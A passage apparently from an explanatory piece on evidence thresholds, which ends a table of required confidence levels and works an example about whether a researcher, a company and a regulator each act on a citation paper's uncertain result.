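| Rely on it for medical or legal searches | Nine times | 90% | Both, with questions written by critics |
| Relax a safety rule because of it | Ninety-nine times | 99% | All of these, plus a successful rebuild outside the company |

A reader can decide whether to suspend judgement by working out the belief twice, once with the most favourable plausible values for the missing facts and once with the least favourable. For the citation paper, where the number of attempts is unknown, this gives 93 and 31 percent. Both are above the 9 percent a researcher needs to try the method and below the 99 percent a regulator needs to relax a rule, so the researcher can go ahead and the regulator shouldn't. A company that wants to put the method in a product needs 50 percent, which lies between the two results, so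 it should suspend judgement and either ask how many methods were tried or run its own repeat. If it can't wait, it should choose the option that is easier to undo.
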